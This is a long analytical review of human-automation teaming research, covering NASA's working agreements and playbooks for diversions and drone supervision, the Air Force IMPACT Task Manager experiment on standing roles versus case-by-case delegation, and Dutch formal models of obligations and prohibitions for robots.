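R-HATS is a software agent that the company Human Automation Teaming Solutions developed for NASA's ground station. When an operator calls a play, such as one for an airport closure, R-HATS works out which tasks the situation requires. Ho and colleagues write that it can then act on its own to find diversion airports and send new routes to the aircraft when this is "safe and appropriate".

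NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018), a presentation on the same line of work, describes a way for the operator to decide in advance what is safe and appropriate, and calls the result a working agreement. The operator sets thresholds for measures such as risk, delay and fuel. The agent gets possible solutions from a route planner and compares them with the thresholds to determine how much freedom it has to act on each. It puts the solutions that need the least human involvement first, then sorts them by the measure the operator considers most important.

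Suppose snow closes an airport while four aircraft are flying there. The ground station alerts the operator, who calls the airport-closure play. The table shows the four possible settings with an invented case for each, assuming that the most cautious threshold takes precedence.

| Setting | What happens | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | The agent acts and informs the operator | A nearby airport has good weather and the detour is short, so the agent sends the route |
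| Veto | The agent shows its solutions and carries one out unless the operator intervenes | The best airport is safe, but passengers face a long delay |
| Select | The agent offers several options and waits for the operator to choose | Strong crosswinds make every airport within reach somewhat risky |
| Manual | The operator does the task | The aircraft is short of fuel and no option meets the thresholds |

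The first aircraft's route is sent without the ground operator's approval, and the second's is sent unless the operator intervenes. The operator must decide for the third and fourth. A display shows the progress of the play and a checklist of who does what, and the operator can override the settings. In NASA's wider concept, the pilot on board must also agree to a diversion, and air traffic control must approve it.

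Unlike the Dutch limits, these thresholds let the machine's permission depend on the likely consequences of a particular decision. The auto setting also requires the machine to inform the operator, which the highest Dutch level did not require.

The agent's freedom depends on its own estimates, which is a weakness. If the planner underestimates the risk of landing at an airport, the agent may rank that airport too highly and also send the route without the operator's approval. The operator would then be least involved in one of the cases where a second opinion mattered most. An independent check on the risk estimate would help, as would a rule that certain kinds of diversion always require approval.

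Battiste and colleagues write that operators can delegate tasks but that "only the human can execute the final action". They also want levels of automation to change through prior agreements. These two NASA principles are in tension, because the auto setting fits the first only if setting a threshold before the flight counts as the human's decision. NASA went further and presented working agreements as a path to full autonomy. As operators learn how reliable the automation is, they can loosen the thresholds and step in less often, but they would then get less practice for the cases that still need them.

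### The flight-following study

The fifth experiment tested a simpler version of the plays. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (2017), Brandt, Lachter and colleagues recruited four dispatchers and two airline pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant ran two 50-minute scenarios, one with the teaming features and one without, in an order that varied between participants. Each participant followed up to 30 simulated aircraft and had to arrange about six diversions per scenario, for reasons such as bad weather, an open cargo door or a sick passenger. Research staff played the pilots of these aircraft.

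The participants could call 13 plays. The play for a medical emergency, for example, made the planner give extra weight to medical facilities and arrival time. In one case the planner recommended Cheyenne, where a trauma centre was three nautical miles from the airport. Denver's airport was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther from the runway. With the teaming features on, the operator could see these factors in a table and change their weights with sliders. An electronic checklist showed the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. The operator always had to approve and send the new route, so the experiment did not test the auto or veto settings.

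Participants strongly preferred the version with the teaming features. Brandt and colleagues reported the ratings. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, reported times and eye movements from the same sessions.

| Measure | With features | Without features | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred automation (1 = without, 9 = with) | 8.50 | Same scale | Preference |
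| Confidence in the diversions they chose (out of 9) | 7.83 | 6.33 | Opinion; significant |
| Acceptability of the planner's advice (out of 9) | 6.67 | 5.33 | Opinion; not significant |
| Time per flight-plan change | 101.2 seconds | 63.7 seconds | Performance; significant |
| Number of flight-plan changes measured | 3.3 | 3.0 | Performance; not significant |
| Time looking at the planner | 53.6 seconds | 27.5 seconds | Behaviour; significant |

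The clearest performance result was therefore that participants took about 37 seconds longer to make each change with the teaming features, even though they rated their workload lower. Adjusting the sliders does not seem to explain all of the delay. When participants did not adjust the sliders, they looked at the planner for about 42 seconds, compared with 27.5 seconds without the features, although with six people this difference was not significant.

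Strybel and colleagues raised the possibility that the slower decisions were better, but the published measures do not include the quality of the chosen airports. A dispatcher planning around bad weather can usually spare an extra half minute, but a crew with a fire on board may not be able to. Participants also spent less time looking at other displays (9.6 seconds against 15.5), though the difference was just short of significance. They may have found what they needed in one place, or checked the planner's advice less.

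For a fire in the lavatory, five of the six participants used the sliders to change the weight on distance. For every other event, at most two participants changed anything. The preset weights for the fire play probably did not match what experienced operators wanted. A designer working alone might never have noticed this mismatch, but a team could use this kind of record to revise its plays.

The preference ratings should carry less weight than their size suggests, because participants knew which version was new and gave their final ratings to the team developing it. They were also less enthusiastic about handing over decisions. When asked whether they would rely on the planner without hesitation, their ratings averaged near the middle of the scale for both versions, and one participant said it still needed "some TLC to be trusted".

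### The problem of testing a package

This study tested several features at once, which is the biggest objection to using it as evidence for working agreements. The version with the teaming features had the electronic checklist, the table of factors and the sliders, while the other had a paper checklist and a plain ranking of airports. The two accounts of the study differ on whether participants without the features could see the planner's written reasons. If the features helped, it is impossible to tell whether the division of roles or the explanations were responsible.

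Participants could also call plays in both versions, so the study can't show what plays add. The checklist, which assigned each step to the person or the machine, is the closest the study comes to testing an agreement. But the checklist may also have reduced the work. One participant said it "eliminated a couple of the steps". A paper list and an electronic one also differ in convenience, regardless of how they assign roles.

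The design is defensible because Brandt and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the features and get feedback before developing them further. They also meant the features to support one another. An operator who can see the factors behind a recommendation has more use for sliders that change those factors. Testing every combination of just three features would require eight versions of the ground station, far too many for six participants.

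A smaller comparison would still be useful. Researchers could show half the participants a checklist that assigns each step to the person or the machine, and the other half the same steps without the assignments, keeping everything else the same.

### Plays in the cockpit

For the sixth experiment, NASA's team moved the tools to a tablet in the cockpit. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the teaming features and three without. The pilots preferred having the features, but Battiste and colleagues found no differences in ratings of workload, situation awareness or trust. In *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming*, Cover, Reichlen and colleagues also found that airline pilots viewed such tools favourably. The sixth experiment again tested the features as a package, and it did not compare different divisions of work.

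Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa (2021) built a playbook for a pilot flying with an autonomous co-pilot. The pilot could call a play and modify it during the flight by changing who did which task. Twenty pilots tried the playbook interface in a simulator and preferred it for working with the co-pilot. This result is again a preference, and the main findings concern what the pilots said about teamwork.

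*Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* (Tokadlı and Dorneich, 2023) reports that the pilots felt delegation had made them supervisors. They were willing to give the autonomous co-pilot as many tasks as they could and did not expect much more work than in a two-pilot cockpit. They used the playbook display to follow what it was doing and why. Some pilots whose views of the autonomous co-pilot had changed still said they would rather fly with a human.

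The division of work in this evaluation was adjustable, but the evaluation did not compare the performance of pilots who could change the roles with that of pilots who could not, as an experiment on working agreements would need to do. Pilots' expectations about workload are also a poor substitute for a comparison group of two-pilot crews, because someone who has just flown a short simulation may find it hard to judge how supervising a machine would feel on a long flight with several problems.

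The 2023 comparison adds a second setting, deep-space missions. Tokadlı and Dorneich used documents and expert interviews to derive requirements for what people and machines would need to do, 33 for single-pilot flights and 22 for deep-space missions. An agreement would have to meet different needs in each setting. A pilot may need to hand over a task quickly, while a crew near Mars may wait 20 minutes for a message to reach Earth and another 20 for the reply. The crew and its onboard assistant would therefore need the authority to handle emergencies in which mission control would lead the response today.

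Plays also have a limitation in single-pilot flight, because a pilot who has lost consciousness can't call one. Tokadlı and Dorneich propose that the autonomous system check whether the pilot is incapacitated or performing badly and that, if so, the team reconsider who does what. Both sides would need to know the terms of any transfer of authority before take-off, including how the system decides that the pilot can't respond and how a pilot who is merely busy can stop the transfer.

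In the space case, 44 participants worked with an assistant in a simulated Mars station. One version put all the assistant's messages in a single text and audio panel. Another also showed its actions on the displays where they took effect. Participants resolved problems faster with the single panel when they had little to do, and faster with the distributed display when they were busy. The experiment varied how people saw the assistant's work, not how the work was divided. Still, it suggests that a team may most need to see its agreement in action when people are busy and have little time to work out what the machine is doing.

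After studying several crew arrangements, NASA researchers concluded that human pilots were critical to recovering from abnormal events, even when only one pilot was on board (reported in Werfelman, 2018).

### An assistant for wildfire drones

The next study in this line tested the plays with and without some of the help that surrounded them. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2024), by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, ten certified drone pilots supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire, both with and without a software assistant. Either way, they had the same three plays, which sent drones back to base, gave one drone's route to another or landed them at once. The pilot always decided whether to use a play.

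Without the assistant, the pilots had to notice problems themselves. The assistant monitored for problems and gave the pilots a risk score from 0 to 100, messages when the score changed, and a recommended play once it reached 50. In the terms of a working agreement, the researchers gave the machine a duty to notify and a duty to suggest a response, but left the pilot's authority unchanged.

Without the assistant, only two of the ten pilots used a play when one drone's battery began to drain too fast, and most failed to notice the problem. Five acted when the weather worsened for all four drones. With the assistant, all ten acted in both situations. Dulchinos and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and report no significant difference in objective performance. However, an exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.008 for the battery problem, which would meet the usual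 standard for significance, and 0.06 for the weather, which would narrowly miss it.

Pilots also responded faster with the assistant. In the weather scenario, they took an average of 33.5 seconds to carry out a play with it and 66.8 seconds without it. The 66.8-second average leaves out the five pilots who never acted, so the comparison understates the difference.

Pilots' ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust hardly changed. Questionnaires can miss lapses in awareness, because pilots who don't notice a failing battery have no extra work to report and may not realise that their awareness was poor. If the researchers had relied only on those ratings, they would have missed the study's most important result.

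The study supports giving a machine a duty to notify, but conditions were favourable because the researchers scripted the warnings and the recommended plays suited the problems. In real use, an assistant would sometimes raise false alarms or miss a problem, and pilots who had come to rely on it might then do worse than pilots who kept watch themselves. The researchers also introduced the warnings and recommendations together. Testing a version that reported the risk but left the pilot to find a play would show whether notification alone was enough.

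### One supervisor for three air taxis

In July 2026, Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, announced the results of a simulation with NASA in which one person on the ground supervised three autonomous aircraft. The motives had changed little since 2012. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* cites rising demand for cargo flights, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots. But there was no longer a human partner in the cockpit, so the supervisor was the only pilot for all three aircraft.

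The teams decided in advance how to divide much of the work. The aircraft flew themselves along set routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wisk's supervisors watched them, spoke to air traffic controllers and dealt with problems. The controllers came from NASA and used their existing procedures. Brinkmann reports in Aerospace America that the simulations ran for four days and sometimes gave a supervisor more than one emergency at a time.

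Wisk concluded that one person can safely manage three aircraft. The researchers measured response times, delays, situation awareness and workload, but the company's announcement gives no figures for these measures and describes no comparison with a different number of aircraft or a different division of work. The simulation is therefore evidence that this arrangement is feasible on these routes, but it does not show whether its rules improved the supervisors' performance.

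Other NASA research suggests why the rules about a supervisor's role may matter more than the number of aircraft. In January 2026, Aerospace America reported on work by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology that raised concerns about one person supervising more than four aircraft. Operators who saw mock-ups of a display for ten aircraft said it would spread their attention too thin. They also expected to leave more routine work to automation so that they could deal with emergencies. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do. A supervisor who must approve every route change may struggle with three aircraft but might manage more if told only about serious problems. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of aircraft at three and varying which decisions need the supervisor's approval.

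## The Air Force test of standing roles against case-by-case delegation

The US Air Force Research Laboratory ran an experiment that varied how a person and a machine divided their tasks, which none of NASA's experiments did. In one arrangement, the teammates had standing roles, and each task went straight to whoever was responsible for it. In the other, every task went to the human operator, who decided case by case whether to hand it over. Teams performed better with standing roles, and the operators reported less workload. Of the early studies, this one comes closest to a direct test of a working agreement, although a member of the research staff played the machine.

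### The IMPACT control station

The researchers used IMPACT, a prototype control station where one operator directs simulated air, ground and sea vehicles to defend a military base. Its developers describe it in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017). The software allocates vehicles, plans their routes and recommends courses of action, and the operator controls it by calling plays.

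*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) gives the example of an operator who wants to watch a building from the air. Once the operator calls the play, an agent recommends a vehicle based on each one's travel time and fuel use. A second program plans the best route around any no-fly zones. A third monitors the play and warns the operator if the vehicle will arrive late.

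The developers reported evaluation results that favoured this approach, and an allied version of the station went to the Autonomous Warrior trial in Australia in 2018. But, as with NASA's packages of features, evaluating the whole system can't show how teammates should divide the work.

A play handles how to watch the building, but the operator still has to notice that the building needs watching, judge whether that is more urgent than the other jobs waiting, and decide who should do it. IMPACT's developers built a separate tool for this, the Task Manager.

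### From a chat message to a task

In IMPACT, operators learn of events through chat messages. The Task Manager monitors the chat for text patterns that call for a particular kind of task. If a guard types that an alarm has gone off at the north fence, for example, the Task Manager can create a task to investigate. In *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management*, Frost, Calhoun and colleagues (2019) explain that the tasks appear as icons designed to help the operator find the necessary actions quickly. The display also shows each task's priority, how recent it is and whether anyone has completed it.

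The designers wanted the list to help operators remember interrupted tasks. Someone who leaves a search to deal with a fuel warning may forget to resume it, and the risk grows as interruptions accumulate. Starting a task from the list also opens the parts of the station needed for it, sometimes with the settings already filled in.

The software will sometimes misread a message, and nobody can list in advance every event that might matter at a base. Operators can therefore create tasks themselves and check the list against the original chat. The designers also planned for the Task Manager to learn from these additions and corrections. They recognised that an operator under stress might not bother to teach it, and that operators would rightly lose trust in software that learned badly. Operators are also likely to be busy during unfamiliar events, which are the ones the software most needs to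 learn about.

The Task Manager breaks a task into steps, which different teammates can take. For the fence alarm, software is well suited to finding the nearest free drone and planning its route, while a person is better placed to judge whether the figure on the video is an intruder or a maintenance worker. Unlike the Dutch division by track, dividing a task by steps lets a person make the judgement in every case and still hand off the routine work around it.

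The designers also intended to record how well people and software performed each kind of step, so that the Task Manager could predict who would do it best. It would then assign work based on those predictions, except where a working agreement limited the possible assignments.

### The agreement inside the Task Manager

The agreement reserves each task for the human, lets the machine do it with the human's permission, or lets the machine do it alone. At a hypothetical base, the machine might run routine patrols alone but need permission to send a drone over a public road, while only the operator could direct a vehicle to block someone's path.

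The middle setting is management by consent. All three settings depend on the kind of task, whereas NASA's thresholds depend on the machine's own estimates. Task-based settings are easier to remember, and they don't give the machine more freedom when it underestimates a danger. They are also cruder, because a patrol in a storm gets the same setting as a patrol on a calm day unless somebody lists them as separate tasks.

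The designers presented their case for working agreements as a "design pattern", a template software engineers use to record a recurring problem, a solution and the solution's side effects. They recommended an agreement wherever two parties must cooperate but make decisions in different ways. The Task Manager has algorithms, sensor data and performance records, while the operator may know that the harbour matters more than usual tonight because an important ship is due. An agreement lets the operator's knowledge influence choices the software will later make on its own. The designers also expected people to trust the software more if they could predict what it would do.

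An agreement also affects when tasks are assigned. People in a human team take on a job partly because they are willing to, and team researchers count this motivation among the factors that affect performance. A software agent has no such willingness, so its designers have to specify which tasks it takes and when. In IMPACT, the agreement specifies this before the tasks arrive.

The operator then has to trust the agent to pick up the tasks the agreement gives it and to do them well enough. Clear terms help mainly with the first. An operator can be certain that the agent will investigate a fence alarm without knowing whether it can tell a deer from an intruder.

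The designers added an "ultimate override", which lets the operator take full control of a piece of work at any time. The agreement then no longer applies to that work. They considered the override necessary where a person is legally responsible for the outcome, or where the software's model of the situation is known to be inadequate. But they saw drawbacks. During an override, the software only carries out orders, and the shared understanding of who does what disappears. Operators who can easily overrule the software may also trust it less than it deserves. If they used the override every few minutes, the team would be left with something close to case-by-case delegation.

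These were arguments about what agreements should do, and the designers planned experiments to test them. The 2018 version also lacked an important part of the idea, a way for operators to edit the permissions. The designers had set the permissions themselves and planned to add editing later. An operator who knew about the ship in the harbour therefore couldn't change the terms to allow for it. The agreement could still make the software predictable, but its rules were imposed on the operator.

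### Two ways to run the same mission

For the experiment, the researchers gave the operator a teammate. Frost and colleagues explain that each had their own vehicles and coordinated with the other through the Task Manager. Twelve of the 24 participants worked with a human teammate, and the other twelve worked with one presented as autonomous.

Each participant completed four 30-minute missions, two with standing roles and two with case-by-case delegation. Each pair included one mission of low complexity and one of high complexity. The researchers could therefore compare each person's results under the two arrangements, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill. The comparison between human and "autonomous" teammates lacks this advantage because it is between two separate groups of twelve people.

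Suppose a message reports that part of the fence has gone unwatched for an hour. If patrols are the teammate's standing responsibility, the task goes to the teammate, who can send a vehicle at once while the operator carries on with other work. Under case-by-case delegation, the task goes to the operator, who has to open it, consider whether the teammate has a suitable vehicle free, and either assign the task or keep it. If the operator is busy tracking an intruder, the fence stays unwatched even if the teammate has nothing to do.

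The researchers regarded case-by-case delegation as supervision and standing roles as teamwork. But both are working agreements, because in both the teammates know the rules beforehand. Under case-by-case delegation, the rule is that the operator decides who does each task. The experiment therefore compares an agreement that settles who does which tasks with one that settles only who assigns them. It doesn't show what happens to a team with no agreement, in which two people might both respond to an alarm or each assume the other had.

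### Better performance with less work

The preliminary results were the participants' own ratings. With standing roles, they reported lower workload, rated their situation awareness higher and thought the team had performed better. The final results also included measured performance, which standing roles improved on every measure the researchers used. Workload was again lower.

Every measure improved, but these improvements are not independent confirmations because the measures came from the same missions. A team that starts its tasks earlier will tend to finish more of them and finish them sooner.

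Unlike the Dutch naval evaluation, this experiment also found a fall in workload, perhaps because the Dutch officers could always find another track to look at. Standing roles took a whole category of decisions away from the Air Force operators, who had no obvious similar work to fill the time.

Team performance did not differ between participants with a human teammate and those with an "autonomous" one. Human pairs communicated more, and participants rated the human teammate higher on trust and reliability.

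A confederate from the research staff played the machine, so people did the teammate's work in both groups and similar performance was to be expected. The equal performance is therefore not good evidence that autonomous teammates work well. With only twelve participants in each group, the experiment also had little statistical power to detect a modest difference.

The trust ratings are more informative for the same reason. Participants rated a person as less reliable when that person was playing a machine, although the team performed about as well. They may have already doubted machines, or the sparser communication may have given them less reason for confidence. Either way, someone building a real agent can't assume that good performance alone will earn it as much trust as a human teammate gets.

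Such doubts could do more harm under case-by-case delegation, because an operator who distrusts the teammate can simply keep the tasks. With standing roles, the teammate gets its share whatever the operator thinks of it. This helps if the doubts are unfounded, as they seem to have been here, but it would be dangerous with an unreliable teammate, because the operator's reluctance to delegate would no longer protect the mission.

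### What the operators could see

Participants also rated the Task Manager on a scale from 1 to 5, and Frost and colleagues report the averages:

| Statement | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The overall look and feel was effective | 4.38 | 0.49 |
| The icons were intuitive | 4.04 | 0.81 |
| Tasks had the right priority | 4.46 | 0.66 |
| It was clear which steps to take | 4.42 | 0.65 |

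If all 24 participants answered, the first rating's average of 4.38 and small spread mean that 15 of them chose 4 and nine chose 5. Opinions of the icons varied more.

The complaints are more relevant to the division of work than the ratings are. In the original design, the circle around each icon was solid if the operator had the task, dotted if the teammate had it, and drawn in dots and dashes if both did. Participants wanted to see how much work they had and how it was distributed without inspecting every circle. They also had to open a task to see which of its steps were complete, and they found it hard to tell which plays belonged to which task.

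The redesign groups tasks into columns by who has them. A bar under each icon shows the number of steps and fills up as the teammates complete them. Each task has the same colour as its plays. Participants disagreed about whether the display should always show the teammate's tasks, but all valued being able to look those tasks up. The new version therefore shows only the operator's tasks and the shared ones until the operator asks for the rest.

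Hiding the teammate's column suits standing roles well, because the operator doesn't need it to decide who gets the next task. Under case-by-case delegation, the operator would lose some of the information needed to decide well. The best display may therefore depend on the team's working agreement, and an operator who switches agreements may need a different view.

Frost and colleagues expected operators to perform better with the redesign and suggested comparing the two versions in a later experiment. They also planned to let teammates borrow each other's vehicles for a set period or a particular task. These loans would need their own terms. For example, both operators should know in advance whether the owner can recall a borrowed drone if an alarm sounds on the owner's side of the base.

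### How much of the gain came from the agreement

The researchers attributed the benefit of standing roles to a "pre-established working agreement". Both teammates knew from the start who would do what, so the operator didn't have to work it out during the mission. Case-by-case delegation added those decisions to the operator's other work, and overloaded operators assigned tasks that the teammate had to send back.

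Those returned tasks are the best evidence for the explanation because they show one way delegation goes wrong. To delegate well, an operator has to know what the teammate can take on, which is hard to keep track of when busy. A poor assignment then makes the overload worse, because the operator spends time handing the task over, has to deal with it again when it comes back, and has less time left to do it. The duty to send back an unsuitable task at least keeps it from sitting unnoticed in the teammate's list.

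Still, the operators would probably have reported less workload under any system that spared them these decisions, even one whose rules nobody had explained. An agreement is supposed to add predictability to automatic assignment, so that people can plan around who will act. The experiment introduced automatic assignment and predictability together, so it can't separate their effects.

The Air Force test also left out an obvious compromise, in which the Task Manager proposes a teammate for each task and the operator confirms the choice with one click. This would remove most of the effort of deciding while keeping the operator's right to decide. If it worked as well as standing roles, the case for fixing roles in advance would be weaker. However, Olson and Sarter's study of airline pilots suggests that operators might get into the habit of approving every proposal without checking it.

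The display's dotted circles may have exaggerated the advantage of standing roles. Participants complained that they couldn't quickly see how the work was distributed, and operators needed this information to delegate case by case. With the redesigned Task Manager, they might have assigned fewer tasks that the teammate had to return.

Using a confederate also limits the result. A person can usually see why a task is unsuitable and send it back promptly, but software may not detect the problem and attempt the task anyway, or may return a task it could have done. Standing roles would not necessarily prevent either mistake, and they could make the first harder to notice because the operator would never have handled the task. A confederate also knows which arrangement is in use and might work slightly faster under the one the researchers expected to succeed.

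Putting a competent person in the agent's role let the researchers study the arrangement without first building an excellent agent. A real agent in 2019 would have had faults, and participants might have spent the missions coping with them. The result is best read as a forecast of what standing roles could do for a team whose machine is about as capable as a trained staff member.

The order of the missions also causes a problem, because low-complexity missions always came first and participants had more practice by the time they reached the harder ones. Practice would tend to hide the harm done by complexity. It could also distort any estimate of whether standing roles help more in difficult missions, because people may learn one arrangement faster than the other. The main comparison, between standing roles and case-by-case delegation, is safer because every participant used both arrangements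 at both levels of complexity.

The researchers also wrote both the roles and the missions. They had good reason to choose roles that suited the events, since a mission full of events that fell between two roles would have made little sense as a first test. At a real base, the person who writes the roles doesn't know what will happen. Whether the advantage holds there could depend on how often the roles turn out to be wrong and how hard they are to correct.

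### The price of an exception

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a 30-minute mission contains 30 tasks that the operator could hand over, and each takes 10 seconds to delegate. Delegating them case by case would take five minutes of the operator's time, a sixth of the mission.

Standing roles take 120 seconds to set up. After that, a task that fits the roles takes none of the operator's time. A task that doesn't fit is an exception and takes 60 seconds, because the operator has to notice that it has gone to the wrong teammate, find out what has happened to it and move it. Delegating every task by hand takes 300 seconds. Standing roles take 240 seconds with two exceptions and 300 with three, so they save time only when there are fewer than three.

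Suppose a mission has *N* tasks that each take *d* seconds to delegate. If standing roles take *S* seconds to set up and *x* seconds to correct for each exception, they save time when there are fewer than (*Nd* − *S*) / *x* exceptions. The table shows this threshold for missions of different lengths, using the same invented times.

| Tasks in the mission | Time to delegate them all | Exceptions at which the costs are equal | Share of tasks |
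|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 seconds | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 300 seconds | 3 | 10% |
| 60 | 600 seconds | 8 | 13% |
| 120 | 1,200 seconds | 18 | 15% |

Setting up standing roles can't save time in a mission with 12 tasks or fewer. In longer missions, the setup time is spread over more tasks, so the team can tolerate a larger share of exceptions, but always less than one in six, because each exception takes as much time as six ordinary delegations. To tolerate more, the team would have to correct exceptions faster. A display that shows who has each task might help, as might a teammate that promptly reports when a task doesn't belong to it.

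The calculation is biased against standing roles in at least two ways. First, the operator can set up the roles before the mission, when there is less time pressure. Counting only time spent during the mission, standing roles save time until the fifth exception. Second, the calculation assumes that every delegation succeeds, but overloaded operators in the experiment sometimes chose badly. If the teammate sends back four of the 30 tasks and each return takes another 30 seconds, case-by-case delegation takes 420 seconds. Standing roles then save time with up to four exceptions, even with set-up time included.

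In another respect, it overstates the benefit of standing roles, because it treats all seconds as equal. Exceptions are more likely when something unusual is happening, and the operator is probably already busy then. Losing a minute to retrieve a misdirected patrol matters little during a quiet spell, but during an attack it could outweigh all the time that the roles had saved earlier.

A team can also use standing roles for some kinds of task and delegate others case by case. Suppose that 20 of the 30 tasks are fence alarms and ten concern unidentified boats. Setting up roles takes 60 seconds for each kind, and the alarms produce one exception and the boats two. Using roles for both kinds takes 300 seconds in total, the same as delegating every task by hand. Using roles only for the alarms takes 120 seconds, and delegating the ten boats case by case takes 100, so the total is 220 seconds,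 a saving of 80. The Task Manager's agreement already allowed a different setting for each kind of task. Someone would have to know which tasks produce the exceptions to use it this way, but the operators who dealt with them every day could not yet edit the settings.

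## Written permissions and prohibitions for robots: the Dutch research

Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, and Delft University of Technology let people accept, reject and change agreements during a mission, which the Air Force operators could not do. Software had to read the terms, work out whether they applied and act on them. The agreements therefore had to be more exact than a spoken briefing and express more than the upper and lower limits of the earlier Dutch naval system.

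### The structure of an obligation

Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) at TNO divide agreements into obligations and prohibitions. In their examples, a ground robot must notify a human worker when it detects a potentially hostile target, and a drone must not fly above a village.

Every agreement has a debtor, who owes the behaviour, and a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it. The antecedent is the condition that triggers the agreement, and the consequent is what the debtor must then do or avoid. The table shows these parts for both examples. The drone's creditor and antecedent are invented, as are all the times.

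| Part | Ground robot's obligation | Drone's prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor (who) | Ground robot 2 | Drone 3 |
| Creditor (toward whom) | The human worker | The commander |
| Antecedent (in what context) | The robot detects a potentially hostile target | The drone is in the air |
| Consequent (what action) | Notify the worker | Do not fly above the village |
| Deadline (how soon) | 10 seconds after detection | None |
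| Lifespan (until when) | The end of the patrol | The end of the mission |

The deadline is how long the robot has to report after it detects a target, while the lifespan is how long the agreement stays in force. Without a deadline, nobody could establish until the patrol ended that the robot had broken its obligation, because it might still report. The prohibition needs no deadline because the drone breaks it as soon as it crosses the village.

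The antecedent also needs careful wording. The robot's duty begins when it detects a target, so a robot whose camera misses a gunman has not broken the agreement. If the condition were "when a hostile target is present", the robot would breach the agreement but be no better at finding gunmen. An agreement can govern what the robot reports, but how well it detects targets is a separate engineering problem.

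An agreement starts as a proposal, which the debtor can accept or reject. After acceptance, nothing happens until the antecedent becomes true. The debtor then either satisfies the agreement before the deadline or violates it. The parties can generally cancel an agreement unless a higher rule prevents it. People can be debtors too. In another of van Diggelen and colleagues' examples, Lawrence must notify Lisa if he pauses his task to deal with something more pressing.

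They compare such agreements to contracts, because each one holds between particular parties. A policy is more like a law, because it applies to a whole group. For example, a policy might require all team members to tell the leader when they switch tasks. The difference matters when the team changes. If drone 3 breaks down and drone 4 replaces it, a policy against flying above the village already covers drone 4, but an agreement with drone 3 does not.

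### Directing an agent without dictating each action

The prohibition on flying above the village leaves the drone free to choose any other route. Van Diggelen and colleagues value this because it lets people direct an agent from outside without controlling its internal decisions. Rules in the same form can express the plan for one patrol, the rules of engagement for an operation, or a doctrine that applies for the machine's whole life.

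They also wanted agents to have alternatives to obeying an order. Suppose a commander tells a drone to return to the command post. If its battery is too low, it should report this instead of trying and failing. If the flight would expose it to enemy fire, it should propose a safer course. If it is still photographing an area on earlier orders, the right choice probably depends on how long the photographs will take, and if unsure it should ask. The researchers' message language therefore has separate messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and cancelling an agreement. But they concede that it is hard to define exactly what an order commits the drone to once it has these options.

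Standing rules can also conflict with each other. The agreements are based on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. O(*a*) means that an agent must do *a*, and O(not *a*) means that it must not do *a*. Software can therefore detect a contradiction when one rule requires an action and another prohibits it at the same time. Many practical conflicts are harder to find. For example, a drone that must keep an intruder in view and must not fly above the village has no conflict until the intruder runs into the village.

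Designers could write an exception into the rule's condition, rank the two rules in advance, or require the drone to ask. Asking works only if somebody can answer in time. In mine hunting, one of the scenarios that van Diggelen and colleagues analyse, underwater vehicles may have to solve problems without contact with the ship, so the crew has to agree beforehand on what the vehicles should do when something unexpected happens.

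The software must also connect each rule to the robot's own control program, a connection that Van Diggelen and colleagues call a semantic anchor. They illustrate it with a robot that turns left, turns right and moves straight in an endless loop. To let a person prohibit left turns, a developer adds a variable that records whether the robot may turn left, and the anchor sets it to "false".

This example also shows how a robot can obey a rule and still fail. If each turn is a right angle, the original program moves the robot in a straight line, because the two turns cancel out. Without the left turn, the robot turns right before every move and goes round in a square. A ban on left turns that was only meant to keep the robot out of a side street would therefore stop it from getting anywhere.

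Another robot might choose its path by scoring how desirable each position is. The anchor would then give low scores to positions on the left. This is weaker than a prohibition, because the robot might still turn left if every position on the right scored even lower. Agreements are harder to translate into neural networks, which spread a concept over many elements instead of storing it in one variable. In 2019 the researchers considered how to do this an open question. Language models can now read a rule in plain words, though they may not follow it.

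Van Diggelen and colleagues demonstrated the agreement mechanism with simulated drones guarding a military compound. The software weighed the importance of each piece of news against how busy the commander was, and displayed almost nothing while all was well. The demonstration showed that the parts could run together, but it was not an experiment with users, and the researchers left how to validate such teams to later work.

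### Firefighters and robots in Rotterdam

Firefighters tried agreements of this kind in TRADR, a four-year European Union project on human-robot teams for disaster response. In its scenario, a team explores the site of an industrial accident with ground robots and drones over several missions. The project's aim was to carry what the team learned in each mission over to the next.

Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018), in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements*, asked how few concepts an agreement needs while remaining expressive and flexible. They settled on six: creditor, debtor, antecedent, consequent, lifespan and acceptance. The project's own report, *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues, 2018), describes how the model worked in practice. One agreement could bind several debtors or serve several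 creditors. Software agents checked which accepted agreements were active and carried them out. Team members could accept or change the terms in a settings window, even during a mission.

The researchers tested the system in Rotterdam, at a fire brigade school in June 2017 and at a training plant in November. The agreements in the November evaluation covered communication and task allocation. The robots timed their notifications according to the firefighter's mental workload, which a human observer judged and entered into the database during the mission. The observer let the researchers test the timing rule without a reliable workload sensor, but a real fire crew would not have an observer.

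An earlier Dutch model, described by Giele, Mioch and colleagues (2015) in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, also relied on workload. It adjusted a rescue robot's autonomy to the person's workload and to the cost of switching tasks. In a first experiment, participants' workload mostly responded as the researchers intended, which is evidence for adaptive automation rather than for working agreements.

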